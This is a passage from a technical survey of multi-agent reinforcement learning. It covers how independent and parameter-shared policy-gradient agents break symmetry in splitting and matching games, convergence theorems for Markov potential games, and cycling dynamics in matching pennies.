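In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Fu, Yu and colleagues used this property of noisy gradients to argue that separate policies can learn an optimal solution to the splitting game, which they call the XOR game. Their proof relies on earlier results that stochastic gradient methods escape saddle points under mild conditions. The proof doesn't show which solution the agents will reach. They note in a shorter account, *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), that the solution can depend heavily on the initial policies.

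*Survival of the strictest* (2021) proved a more general result for follow-the-regularized-leader, a related family of methods in which agents add up estimated payoffs and turn the totals into probabilities. When the payoff estimates are noisy, strict equilibria, where any agent that deviates alone does worse, are stable under these methods, but mixed equilibria are not. In the splitting game, the two equilibria where the agents choose different options are strict.

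A strong enough entropy bonus can keep the tie from breaking. With entropy coefficient $\beta$, the bonus adds a term $-\beta x\, p(1-p)$ to each agent's logit gradient, which pushes the logit back towards zero. Near the even mixture, this lowers the growth rate from $1/8$ to $1/8 - \beta/4$, so deviations shrink in every direction when $\beta$ is above 1/2. The coefficient of 0.01 that Christianos and colleagues used would barely slow the growth. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) extends this result to games with many steps, where enough entropy regularization leads softmax policy gradient to a single symmetric joint policy.

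### Can identical agents learn to split?

There is a simple argument that identical agents can never learn to take different roles:

1. The agents start with the same weights.
2. They receive the same observations at every step.
3. Agents with the same weights and observations always make the same update.

If all three premises hold, the agents have the same weights after the first update, and therefore after every later one. They always have $p = q$, so in the splitting game they earn $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2.

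In *DelAC*, Lee and Hung (2026) proved a version of this for actor-critic networks, showing that networks that start out identical and train on the same data in the same order remain identical. Two copies of a random policy can still pick different actions, because only their probabilities have to match, but two copies of a deterministic policy cannot. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) relates this to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that no deterministic procedure can break the symmetry in a network of identical, anonymous computers.

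The argument usually doesn't apply to agents with separate weights, because their updates also depend on the actions they sample. In the round where one picked A and the other B, their logits moved in opposite directions even though they started with identical policies. The third premise therefore fails as soon as the agents act differently. It would hold if they followed exact gradients, or if a programmer accidentally gave them the same stream of random numbers, so that they always chose the same action.

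Giving each agent an index as part of its input makes their observations different and allows them to behave differently, but it doesn't settle which agent takes which option. In the splitting game, the rules give no reason for agent 1 to take A, so initialization and noise still determine who takes what. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an index makes it possible for agents with shared weights to converge to optimal policies. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the index as a test and found that the agents' policies became fully symmetric.

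Private observations help only if they are related in the right way. If two copies receive independent observations with the same distribution, such as separate coin tosses, each picks A with some overall probability $p$, and the bound of $2p(1-p)$ still applies. But if one agent is nearer the left door whenever the other is nearer the right, the single rule "take the nearer door" sends them to different doors every time.

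Memory can also help when the game repeats. Two copies could follow the rule "if we split last time, repeat your choice; otherwise choose at random." They split in the first round half the time, and once they have split they never collide again. Over ten rounds they collide about once on average, for an average reward of 0.9. The rule works only if each agent's observations show which of the previous actions was its own. If all the agents see the same unlabeled list of past actions, their observations are still identical, and the copies can do no better than choosing at random each round.

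### One policy for every agent

Many designers deliberately give the agents a single set of weights. With this parameter sharing, the algorithm sums the gradients from all the agents and updates the common policy, which learns faster because it trains on every agent's data. If the agents' observations are also the same, the joint policy can only move along the line $p = q$.

This restriction has opposite effects in the two games. In the splitting game, the shared policy's return of $2p(1-p)$ is highest at $p = 1/2$, so training leads to the even mixture and an average reward of 1/2. In the matching game, the return of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ is lowest at $p = 1/2$, so training leads away from the even mixture to $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, where the return is 1.

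Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved a general result about where such training ends in common-reward games. If interchangeable agents behave alike under a joint policy, and no small change that keeps them alike improves the return, then the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone, even by a large amount.

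The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy is a local optimum, but one agent could raise the return by switching to some action. Let that agent and every agent interchangeable with it move a small probability $\epsilon$ to that action. The chance that exactly one agent acts differently is proportional to $\epsilon$, and the chance that two or more do is proportional to $\epsilon^2$. For small enough $\epsilon$, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches, so the return rises and the original policy was not a local optimum.

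So once a shared policy has reached a local optimum, retraining a single copy cannot improve the team's return, and at least two agents have to change. At the even mixture in the splitting game, one agent can raise its probability of A to 60% without affecting the return. The other then does best by always choosing B, which raises the return to 0.6.

Emmons and colleagues also proved that a symmetric optimum is stable, meaning it remains a local optimum once the agents are free to differ, if and only if it is deterministic. The theorem excludes degenerate games, such as those where every combination of the actions in a mixture earns the same payoff. In their example of an unstable optimum, two self-driving taxis should serve different groups of passengers. This is the splitting game with 1 added to every payoff.

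A deterministic symmetric optimum can be stable without being the best joint policy. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action $a$, and slightly more if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$. If the robots shared a policy and aimed for the second outcome, they would do best by each choosing $b$ with probability 0.1, but they would succeed only about 39% of the time. Always choosing $a$ is therefore the better shared policy, and small changes to the robots' individual policies do not improve on it.

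To estimate how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated random games with two to five agents and two to five actions, 100 of each size. They searched for the best symmetric policy in each game 20 times, 10 with a standard optimizer and 10 with the replicator dynamics, a model of evolving populations. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites earlier work that formally connects these dynamics to softmax policy gradient. The best policy they found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. It was never mixed in a second class of games, where agents always earn the most by all choosing the same action. How much a team loses by sharing a policy therefore depends on whether the task rewards agents for behaving differently from each other.

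Finding a symmetric equilibrium can still be hard. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) proved that in common-reward games these equilibria are the points where gradient methods on symmetric policies can stop. It also proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class of problems with no known fast general algorithm.

### What happens with more agents

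Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, trained agents on larger versions of the splitting and matching games, with $n$ agents and $n$ actions. If $k$ agents, including itself, chose the same action, an agent earned $1/k$ in splitting, so a unique choice earned 1, and $1/(n-k+1)$ in matching. Each episode lasted ten rounds, and all agents saw the same list of actions from the previous round. They learned with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method without a critic. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

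| Agents | Splitting: separate policies | Splitting: shared policy | Splitting: shared, with index | Matching: separate policies | Matching: shared policy | Matching: shared, with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

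The shared policy solved the matching task perfectly. In the splitting task, it scored what agents get when they all choose the same action, which is worse than choosing at random. Two agents that randomize evenly would average 0.75, because they still get 0.5 when they choose the same action.

Separate policies scored highest in splitting, but the larger teams had learned very little. The team of 16 earned 0.64, the same as it would by choosing uniformly at random. In matching, random choice would earn 0.33, 0.14 and 0.07 with 4, 8 and 16 agents, almost exactly the scores in the table. After 10,000 training steps, these agents still seem to be choosing uniformly at random.

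Adding an index to the shared policy helped less than Terry and colleagues' proof might suggest. Tessera and colleagues traced the problem to conflicting gradients, where an update that moved one agent towards its role often moved another away from its own. In splitting, a policy that saw only the index did better than one that saw both the index and the past actions, because its gradients for different agents were nearly independent and interfered less. HyperMARL therefore uses a separate network that takes an agent's index and produces the weights of that agent's policy. In a task where four agents had to collect different pieces of food, it did about as well as fully separate policies.

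Fu and colleagues studied a stricter version of splitting called the permutation game. $N$ agents each choose one of $N$ actions and earn 1 only if all the choices differ, so there are $N!$ optimal assignments. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward, so random play succeeds 9% of the time. Separate policies always settled on a single assignment, because agents that choose independently cannot mix several assignments without sometimes choosing the same action.

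A policy can cover every assignment if the agents choose in turn and see the choices already made. Fu and colleagues trained such a policy, which they call auto-regressive, and it used all 24 assignments. But its agents have to communicate their actions within each step, so they no longer act independently.

They also tested Bridge, a game where two agents must swap places across a narrow bridge and one has to wait for the other, much as in the tunnel task. Separate policies and a shared policy with an index both reached the best possible return of −0.48, while a shared policy without an index reached −0.64. Two value-decomposition methods, QMIX and QPLEX, did worse still, at −1.18 and −1.48. These methods build the team's value from a separate value for each agent and assume that each agent can find its part of an optimal joint action by itself. That assumption fails in the splitting game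 because whether A is the right choice depends on what the partner chooses.

No single arrangement was best on more complicated tasks. Fu and colleagues used MAPPO to compare the three kinds of policy on ten StarCraft maps. With five marines against six, the median win rate was 89% for a shared policy with an index, 35% for one without, and 44% for separate policies. On the MMM2 map, the rates were 91%, 92% and 13%, in the same order. Fu and colleagues attribute the weakness of separate policies on maps with many agents to the larger number of weights to be trained. In football scenarios with fewer agents, separate policies often matched or beat the shared policy with an index. There is therefore a trade-off between letting agents take different roles and letting them learn from more data.

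### Sharing experience instead of weights

Christianos and colleagues tried to combine these advantages in shared experience actor-critic. Its agents run independent A2C but also learn from one another's experience. When agent $i$ learns from an action that agent $k$ took, it multiplies the update by the ratio of their probabilities for that action, $\pi_i(a)/\pi_k(a)$, to correct for the difference between their policies.

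The table compares this method with independent A2C and with a single shared network. The figures are average returns over five runs.

| Task | Independent | Shared network | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators catching prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, three agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Cooperative foraging, 8 × 8 grid, two agents | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
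| Warehouse, 10 × 20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 11, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |

Shared experience did best in all five tasks. Independent agents beat the shared network in the warehouses but not in the foraging tasks. Christianos and colleagues attribute the shared network's lower returns to its inability to give agents distinct behavior. They also found that independent agents often learned at different speeds. In the warehouse, for instance, a robot that learned early could make all the deliveries and leave the others little to learn from.

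The agents that shared experience remained similar but not identical. Most of the probability ratios were between 0.5 and 1.5. Christianos and colleagues attribute the differences to random initialization and each agent's separate entropy bonus.

These tasks reward exploration more than they test symmetric choices, and the method would be a poor fit for the splitting game. If agent 1 gives its partner's experience full weight, its logit moves on average at

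$$p(1-p)\big[(1-2q) + (1-2p)\big] = 2p(1-p)(1-p-q).$$

This rate and the corresponding rate for agent 2 are both zero whenever $p + q = 1$. If one agent picks A 60% of the time and the other 40%, training would therefore not push their probabilities further apart. Agent 1 learns from its partner's success with B that B is a good action, although B succeeded only because agent 1 had picked A. In the matching game, the same sharing helps by doubling the growth rate near the even mixture to 1/4. Christianos and colleagues assume that the agents' gradients are useful to one another, which is not true in the splitting game.

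### When a tie-breaking rule becomes a convention

Q-learners usually take the action with the highest estimated value, so their designers must decide how to break ties. A common rule is to take the first tied action in the list. Two agents that use this rule match immediately in the matching game but collide in the splitting game.

Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, found that this detail can determine the outcome of a comparison between learning methods. They compared independent Q-learning with central Q-learning, in which each team learns values for its members' joint actions, in a game where two predators chased two prey on a grid. They trained both methods for 200,000 episodes under six combinations of speed and stamina. They then measured how many steps the predators took to make two captures when both teams used the same method.

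At first, the independent learners took the first tied action while the central learners broke ties at random. On an 8 × 8 grid, captures were faster with independent learning in five of the six settings, but central learning was faster in five once both methods broke ties at random. With equal speeds and unlimited stamina, for example, central learning went from 5.5 steps slower to 5.6 steps faster.

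The tie-breaking rule mattered because much of the grid was still unfamiliar. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best and tied with one another. On the large grid, the independent learners had never tried their top-rated action in 51% to 82% of the situations they encountered. Agents that all broke ties by taking the first action in the list, a move to the right, tended to move the same way. On a 5 × 5 grid, which the agents had explored more thoroughly, changing the rule shifted capture times by at most two steps.

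Atif and Atif describe the shared rule as a convention, but it did not produce teamwork. The predators' moves depended more on each other, yet the predators caught prey together no more often than random predators did and gained nothing from hunting as a pair. Most of the effect on capture time came from the prey. These agents were tabular Q-learners, not A2C agents. A2C samples its actions from probabilities, so it needs no tie-breaking rule during training, and Atif and Atif note that exact ties are rare with neural networks. A similar issue can arise if someone evaluates trained A2C agents by always taking their most likely action, because a tiny difference in probability then determines every choice.

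### Seeking a symmetric equilibrium on purpose

Lee and Hung's method, DelAC, keeps identical agents identical by design. It applies to games between two or more teams in which the members of each team are interchangeable and receive the same reward. Lee and Hung proved that every such game has an equilibrium in which all members of a team use the same policy, and DelAC searches for one.

The algorithm first trains a centralized critic to estimate the values of the joint actions. At each step, a solver treats these values as the payoffs of a one-step game and computes an equilibrium that is symmetric within each team. The actor learns to imitate this solution instead of following the gradient of the return. Because teammates are interchangeable, the algorithm needs only one actor per team, and the solver can count how many members choose each action instead of considering every combination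 of their actions.

Lee and Hung tested DelAC on randomly generated games between two teams of two, with two actions per agent. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policies and an equilibrium, which is zero if the two are the same. In 30 games where the teams' interests were only partly opposed, the average was 0.078 for DelAC, 2.276 for independent A2C and 3.343 for IPPO. In 30 zero-sum games, the averages were 0.001, 1.584 and 2.379, respectively.

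The comparison favors DelAC because its solver computes the kind of equilibrium that the test measures. The other methods also shared weights within each team, so these results are weak evidence about agents with separate policies. A low divergence does not guarantee a high return, since the even mixture in the splitting game is also a symmetric equilibrium.

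## Convergence when the agents' interests are aligned

In the matching and splitting games, two agents that take small steps along exact gradients converge to an equilibrium. Several theorems extend this result to games with many agents, states and time steps, provided that one function captures every agent's incentives. A common reward meets this condition.

### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as a stochastic game with a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that satisfies

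$$\Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, all policies and every starting state. When one agent changes its policy alone, this potential function changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. In a common-reward game all agents have the same expected return $U$, so $\Phi = U$ satisfies the definition.

The agents' returns may also differ, but only by terms outside each agent's control:

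$$U_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + D_i(\pi_{-i}).$$

Suppose agent 1 in the door problem earns an extra 0.3 whenever its partner goes left. The bonus doesn't depend on agent 1's own choice, so it leaves agent 1's incentives unchanged and the game still has a potential function.

Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, give an example with congestion. Agents travel through a network, and each link costs $c(k)$ per agent when $k$ agents use it. For a link with $k$ users, the potential includes $c(1) + c(2) + \dots + c(k)$. When an agent joins two others on a link, its cost and the potential both rise by $c(3)$.

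A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if each state is a potential game by itself. In a counterexample from Leonardos and colleagues, agent 1 earns 2 per step in the first state and agent 2 earns 2 per step in the second. Their actions don't affect these immediate rewards, so each state is a potential game. The game changes state if the agents pick different actions and otherwise stays in the same state. Because the agents benefit from being in different states, one always does better by matching the other's action, while the other does better by differing. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes, but every Markov potential game has such an equilibrium, so this game isn't one.

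A game as a whole can also have a potential even when its agents compete in some states. In another example, two agents compete directly in one state, but in the next state each collects the reward that the other has just earned, so their interests coincide over both steps.

### Why separate gradient steps climb one function

Differentiating the definition with respect to agent $i$'s policy gives

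$$\nabla_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi) = \nabla_{\pi_i} \Phi(\pi).$$

Each agent's gradient is its own component of the gradient of $\Phi$. If all agents step along their own gradients at the same learning rate, the joint policy takes one gradient ascent step on $\Phi$, although no agent needs access to $\Phi$ or the other agents' gradients. Each agent's environment still changes as its partners learn, but those changes are part of the joint ascent on $\Phi$.

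This works only if the steps are small, because each gradient assumes that the partners stay where they are. Let the two agents in the splitting game adjust $p$ and $q$ directly, cutting off values below 0 or above 1. Their return is $\Phi = p + q - 2pq$, with gradients $g_1 = 1 - 2q$ and $g_2 = 1 - 2p$. Before any cutoff, a simultaneous step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the return by

$$\eta\,(g_1^2 + g_2^2) - 2\eta^2 g_1 g_2.$$

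The first term is the sum of what each agent would gain by moving alone. The second is the effect of both moving at once, which is a loss when they move in the same direction. If $\eta$ is below 1, the gain is always larger than the loss.

If the agents start at $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, the return is 0.26. With $\eta = 0.25$, it rises to 0.45, then 0.51, and eventually reaches 1. With $\eta = 1.5$, both probabilities drop to 0 and then alternate between 1 and 0. The agents collide every time because both move at once away from the option the other has just favored.

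In larger games, Leonardos and colleagues guarantee progress for the learning rate

$$\eta = \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{2 n \gamma A_{\max}},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has. They tested the method on a game in which eight agents choose among four locations. The agents earn more in company, but if more than four gather in one place, everyone's rewards fall until the group spreads out evenly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives a learning rate of about $10^{-8}$. They used $10^{-4}$, thousands of times larger, and all ten runs reached the expected equilibrium. At $10^{-3}$, the agents did not converge consistently. The bound is therefore very cautious, but steps can still be too large.

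Climbing $\Phi$ eventually brings the agents close to a point where no small change in policy raises $\Phi$. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If its policy has separate probabilities for every state, and play reaches every state, a policy that no small change can improve is a best response. The same holds for every agent, so the joint policy at that point is a Nash equilibrium. The argument treats one agent at a time, so it doesn't show that the joint policy maximizes $\Phi$.

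### The main theorems

The theorems measure progress by the Nash gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. A joint policy with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium.

Leonardos and colleagues analyzed ordinary policy gradient, and Fox and colleagues analyzed natural policy gradient, which rescales each step. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to estimated values in very large state spaces. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a faster convergence rate for natural policy gradient. The table leaves out constants, which depend on the game.

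| Result | Policy | Gradient information | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Separate probabilities for each state | Exact | $1/\epsilon^2$ updates | At least one policy during training is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium |
| Leonardos and colleagues | The same, with forced exploration | Sampled | $1/\epsilon^6$ updates | The same, in expectation |
| Fox and colleagues | Softmax, separate logits for each state | Exact | No rate | The policies converge to an equilibrium |
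| Ding and colleagues | Separate probabilities for each state | Exact | $1/\epsilon^2$ updates | The average gap over training is at most $\epsilon$ |
| Ding and colleagues | Probabilities computed from linear value estimates | Sampled | $1/\epsilon^5$ samples | The same, in expectation |
| Sun and colleagues | Softmax, separate logits for each state | Exact | $1/\epsilon$ updates, after a finite threshold | The average gap over training is at most $\epsilon$ |

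Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of updates in Leonardos and colleagues' bound with exact gradients, and multiplies it by 64 with sampled gradients. The constants are also large. For the eight-agent game, the exact-gradient bound is about $10^{15}$ updates at $\epsilon = 0.1$, even if we set to 1 the two constants that measure how unevenly play covers the states and how much $\Phi$ can vary. The theorem shows that the number of updates grows polynomially, but it doesn't predict training time.

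The sampled version estimates each agent's policy gradient by multiplying the total reward of a complete episode by the gradient of the log probabilities of the agent's actions. It uses no critic, so it avoids the bias that bootstrapping introduces. The agents mix a small amount of random choice into their policies, because the noise in these estimates could otherwise grow without limit as some action probabilities approach zero.

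The softmax gradient multiplies each action's advantage by the action's probability and by how often the state is visited, so agents are slow to learn rarely chosen actions. Natural gradient removes both factors, so each logit moves in proportion to its action's advantage alone. In the matching game, suppose an agent picks A 1% of the time and its partner picks A 70% of the time. The advantage of A is 0.396, but the ordinary gradient on its logit is only 0.00396.

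Fox and colleagues proved that $\Phi$ never decreases under sufficiently small natural-gradient steps and that the policies themselves converge. This is stronger than showing that a good policy appears at some point during training. But Ding and colleagues note that the proof covers only isolated fixed points. Matignon and colleagues' three-action game with $k = 10$ does not have isolated equilibria, because every mixture of $a$ and $c$ is optimal.

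Sun and colleagues' faster rate also requires isolated stationary points and a lasting difference between each agent's best and second-best actions. Their bound applies only once this difference is close to its final value, which may take a long time. In the matching game, the difference is only 0.005 when the partner picks A 50.25% of the time. In their test with three agents and random common rewards, the difference settled above zero.

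A2C follows ordinary softmax gradients. For exact gradients of this kind, Sun and colleagues cite an earlier bound of order $1/\epsilon^2$. The bound also grows with $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that any agent gives to its current best actions, in any state and at any time during training. If an agent ever gives its best action a probability of 0.001, this factor is at least a million. The corresponding factor for natural gradient is $1/c$, which would be at least a thousand.

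Ding and colleagues also modify the update so that agents don't learn more slowly in rarely visited states. Their bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states, and it improves further when all agents share one reward. The general $1/\epsilon^2$ bound contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, while the common-reward bound contains $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second factor is 10,000 times smaller.

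The analysis of sampled learning assumes that, under every joint policy, the value of each agent's actions, averaged over its partners' choices, is a linear function of known features. Errors in the value estimates then add a term to the Nash gap that grows with the cube root of the mean squared error, so halving this term requires reducing the mean squared error to an eighth.

### Equilibria that are not the best ones

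All these theorems allow the agents to end at a poor equilibrium. In the matching game, the agents may converge to the even mixture, with a return of 1/2, as well as to always picking A, with a return of 1. Fox and colleagues point out that different starting policies can lead to limits with different returns.

An approximate guarantee can hold before the agents have learned anything. If both start out picking A 50.25% of the time, neither can gain more than 0.0025 by changing its policy alone, so their initial joint policy is already a 0.01-equilibrium, with a return of about 0.50.

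The gap then rises as the agents improve. When both pick A 75% of the time, the return is 0.625, but either agent could earn 0.75 by always picking A, so the gap is 0.125. The gap falls back toward zero as they approach full coordination. A small Nash gap is therefore a poor indicator of the return.

### A result close to actor-critic

In *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved convergence for agents that learn both values and policies from their own experience. Each agent sees the state and its own reward, but not the other agents' actions or rewards, and need not know that other agents exist. As its critic, it keeps an estimate $q_i(s, a_i)$ for each state and each of its own actions.

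After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then updates its policy in the state it has just left:

$$\pi_i(s) \leftarrow \pi_i(s) + \beta_i\,\big(b_i(s) - \pi_i(s)\big),$$

where $b_i(s)$ puts all the probability on the action with the highest estimated value.

This policy step uses only the order of the estimated action values, while A2C's also uses the size of the difference. Suppose an agent in the matching game picks A half the time, its estimates are accurate and $\beta_i = 0.1$. Its probability of picking A rises to 55% whether its partner picks A 51% or 70% of the time. The A2C gradient on the logit is 0.005 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Near a tie, a tiny error in the estimates can reverse the whole step in Maheshwari and colleagues' method, while a similar error in A2C's action values changes its expected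 step only slightly.

The proof extends Konda and Tsitsiklis's two-speed argument by requiring every agent's policy updates to become negligible compared with every agent's value updates. The value estimates then approach the correct values for the current joint policy. Each move towards a best response raises the potential unless the agents are at an equilibrium.

The policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. The theorem doesn't establish how fast the policies converge or which equilibrium the agents approach. The agents keep choosing random actions at a fixed rate, so their behavior differs from the policies they learn. If both agents in the splitting game have learned to split perfectly but each choose at random 10% of the time, they succeed in 90.5% of rounds.

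### Extensions from 2026

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, extended the theory to agents whose objectives need not be sums of rewards. An objective may depend on how often the agents visit each state and take each action. For example, a team could aim to spread its visits evenly over an area, or an agent could try to match an expert's behavior.

When these objectives have a potential, independent projected gradient ascent needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates with exact gradients. With a simulator that can start from any state and joint action, it needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the agents can learn only from trajectories generated by their current policies, the number rises to about $\epsilon^{-5}$. Halving $\epsilon$ then requires eight times as many trajectories per update and four times as many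 updates.

Ordinary Markov potential games are a special case, so the on-policy result improves on the $1/\epsilon^6$ bound of Leonardos and colleagues. With exact gradients, the number of updates grows with the total number of individual actions rather than the number of joint actions. Five agents with six actions each have 30 individual actions but 7,776 joint actions. Agents must tell one another how often they visit each state and take each action, unless each objective is an ordinary sum of rewards.

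*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) provides bounds for decentralized agents that apply after finitely many steps, not just in the limit. The agents learn from the rewards of the actions they take, either in separate episodes or continuously. The potential can be approximate, so when one agent changes its policy, the change in its return may differ from the change in the potential by up to $\alpha$. The sets of states and actions must still be finite.

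### Which conditions a neural A2C agent meets

These theorems are much narrower than the common summary that independent policy gradient converges in cooperative games. A2C agents with neural networks usually meet only some of the theorems' conditions.

| Condition | Does neural A2C meet it? |
|---|---|
| The game has a potential | Yes, if all agents receive the same reward |
| The policy has separate parameters for each state | No |
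| Every agent sees the full state | Only in some environments |
| Play reaches every state often enough | Not guaranteed |
| Gradients are exact or sufficiently accurate | Not guaranteed |
| Policy steps are small enough | Not guaranteed |

An agent that fails a condition may still converge, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

Separate parameters let an agent improve its behavior in one state without changing it in another. Suppose an agent meets two states equally often, and only action A earns a reward of 1 in the first while only action B does in the second. If its network gives both states the same action probabilities, its return is always 1/2 and its gradient is always zero, although choosing A in the first state and B in the second would earn 1. Most networks can tell such states apart, but their weights affect many states at once, so a zero gradient no longer proves that the agent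 is playing a best response. Ding and colleagues' theorem allows linear value estimates but not general neural networks, which they leave to future work.

The convergence proofs also assume that every agent sees the current state. Maheshwari and colleagues list incomplete information about the state as an open problem. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) addresses partial observation when the agents' dynamics are decoupled, meaning that one agent's actions don't affect how another agent's state changes. Agents that can block each other in a doorway or tunnel don't have decoupled dynamics.

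To ensure exploration, many of the theorems assume that each state has some chance of being the starting state. A task that always begins from the same positions fails this condition. Softmax policies give every action some probability, but that probability can become so small that the agents almost never reach a useful state. A2C's entropy bonus discourages such small probabilities but doesn't set a minimum. In a one-step potential game, the game with the bonus also has a potential, which is $\Phi$ plus every agent's weighted entropy. The agents therefore climb towards an equilibrium of this modified game instead of the original one.

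A2C's gradients are also less accurate than the theorems require. Barakat and colleagues' on-policy theorem uses about $\epsilon^{-3}$ trajectories per update for a target gap of $\epsilon$, so the batch must grow as the gap shrinks. A2C usually keeps its batch size fixed, and a larger batch would not remove the bias that its critic introduces.

The learning rates in the theorems apply to probabilities or logits stored separately for each state, so they don't carry over directly to a neural network. One weight in a network can affect the action probabilities in many states, so a small learning rate for the weights doesn't by itself ensure a small change in the policy.

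## Cycles and lost guarantees when interests conflict

The convergence theorems for potential games rely on a single function that rises whenever one agent improves its own return. When interests conflict, there may be no such function, and agents that follow exact gradients in tiny steps can circle an equilibrium forever.

### An environment that changes with every update

An agent's environment is non-stationary if the rules it faces change during training. The transition probabilities $T_i$ that agent $i$ faces depend on the other agents' policies, and so does its expected reward for action $a_i$. When every agent sees the state, this expected reward is

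$$R_i^k(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j^k(a_j \mid s),$$

where $\pi_j^k$ is agent $j$'s policy after $k$ updates. The environment is stationary for agent $i$ if $R_i^k$ and $T_i$ stay the same throughout training, and non-stationary if another agent's updates change either of them.

If an opponent is learning, old data describes a policy that no longer exists. Suppose the opponent used to pick A 70% of the time and now picks it 30% of the time. An equal mix of old and new rounds gives an estimate of 50%, which is wrong for both periods. Randomness and partial observation don't cause this problem when the other player's policy is fixed. A partner that always picks A with probability 0.7 makes each round unpredictable, but the expected rewards stay the same, so more data gives a better estimate of them. In a card game against a fixed opponent, the agent can't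 see the opponent's hand, but it can learn the link between the hand and the bets because that link doesn't change.

An agent often can't use its own experience to tell these problems apart. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) shows this for agents that learn a model of their environment. An agent that doesn't observe its opponent's actions can't separate the environment's randomness from the opponent's policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where rewards doubled whenever either player chose paper, a model that saw both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model that saw only one player's actions grew during training.

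Non-stationarity doesn't prevent convergence by itself, as the matching game shows.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, agent 1 gets the rewards of the matching game and agent 2 gets those of the splitting game, so agent 1 wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ. The two rewards always add up to 1, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward makes the game zero-sum, meaning the rewards add up to 0, and leaves the gradients unchanged. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each action with probability 1/2, which gives each an expected return of 1/2 under the original rewards.

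This game has no potential function. If both agents start on A, agent 2 gains 1 by switching to B, then agent 1 gains 1 by following, then agent 2 gains 1 by switching back to A, and agent 1 gains 1 by following again. A potential function would have to rise by 4 over these moves, but it would also have to return to its starting value because both agents are back on A.

With one logit per agent, as before, exact gradients in very small steps give

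$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

These are the matching game's equation for agent 1 and the splitting game's equation for agent 2. Now consider the quantity

$$C = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} + \frac{1}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative of $1/(p(1-p))$ with respect to the logit $x$ is $(2p-1)/(p(1-p))$, so

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = (2p-1)(2q-1) + (2q-1)(1-2p) = 0.$$

$C$ therefore never changes. Its minimum is 8, at the even mixture, and each higher value corresponds to a closed loop around that point. For example, suppose agent 1 starts by picking A 75% of the time and agent 2 starts at 50%. Agent 2 learns to pick A less often, and its probability of picking A has fallen to 25% by the time agent 1's has returned to 50%. Agent 1 then continues towards B until it also picks A 25% of the time, while agent 2 turns back towards A. The agents eventually return to where they started.

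Near the even mixture, the equations reduce to $dx/dt \approx y/8$ and $dy/dt \approx -x/8$, which describe a rotation. A small loop takes $16\pi \approx 50$ time units, or about 5,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, and wider loops take longer.

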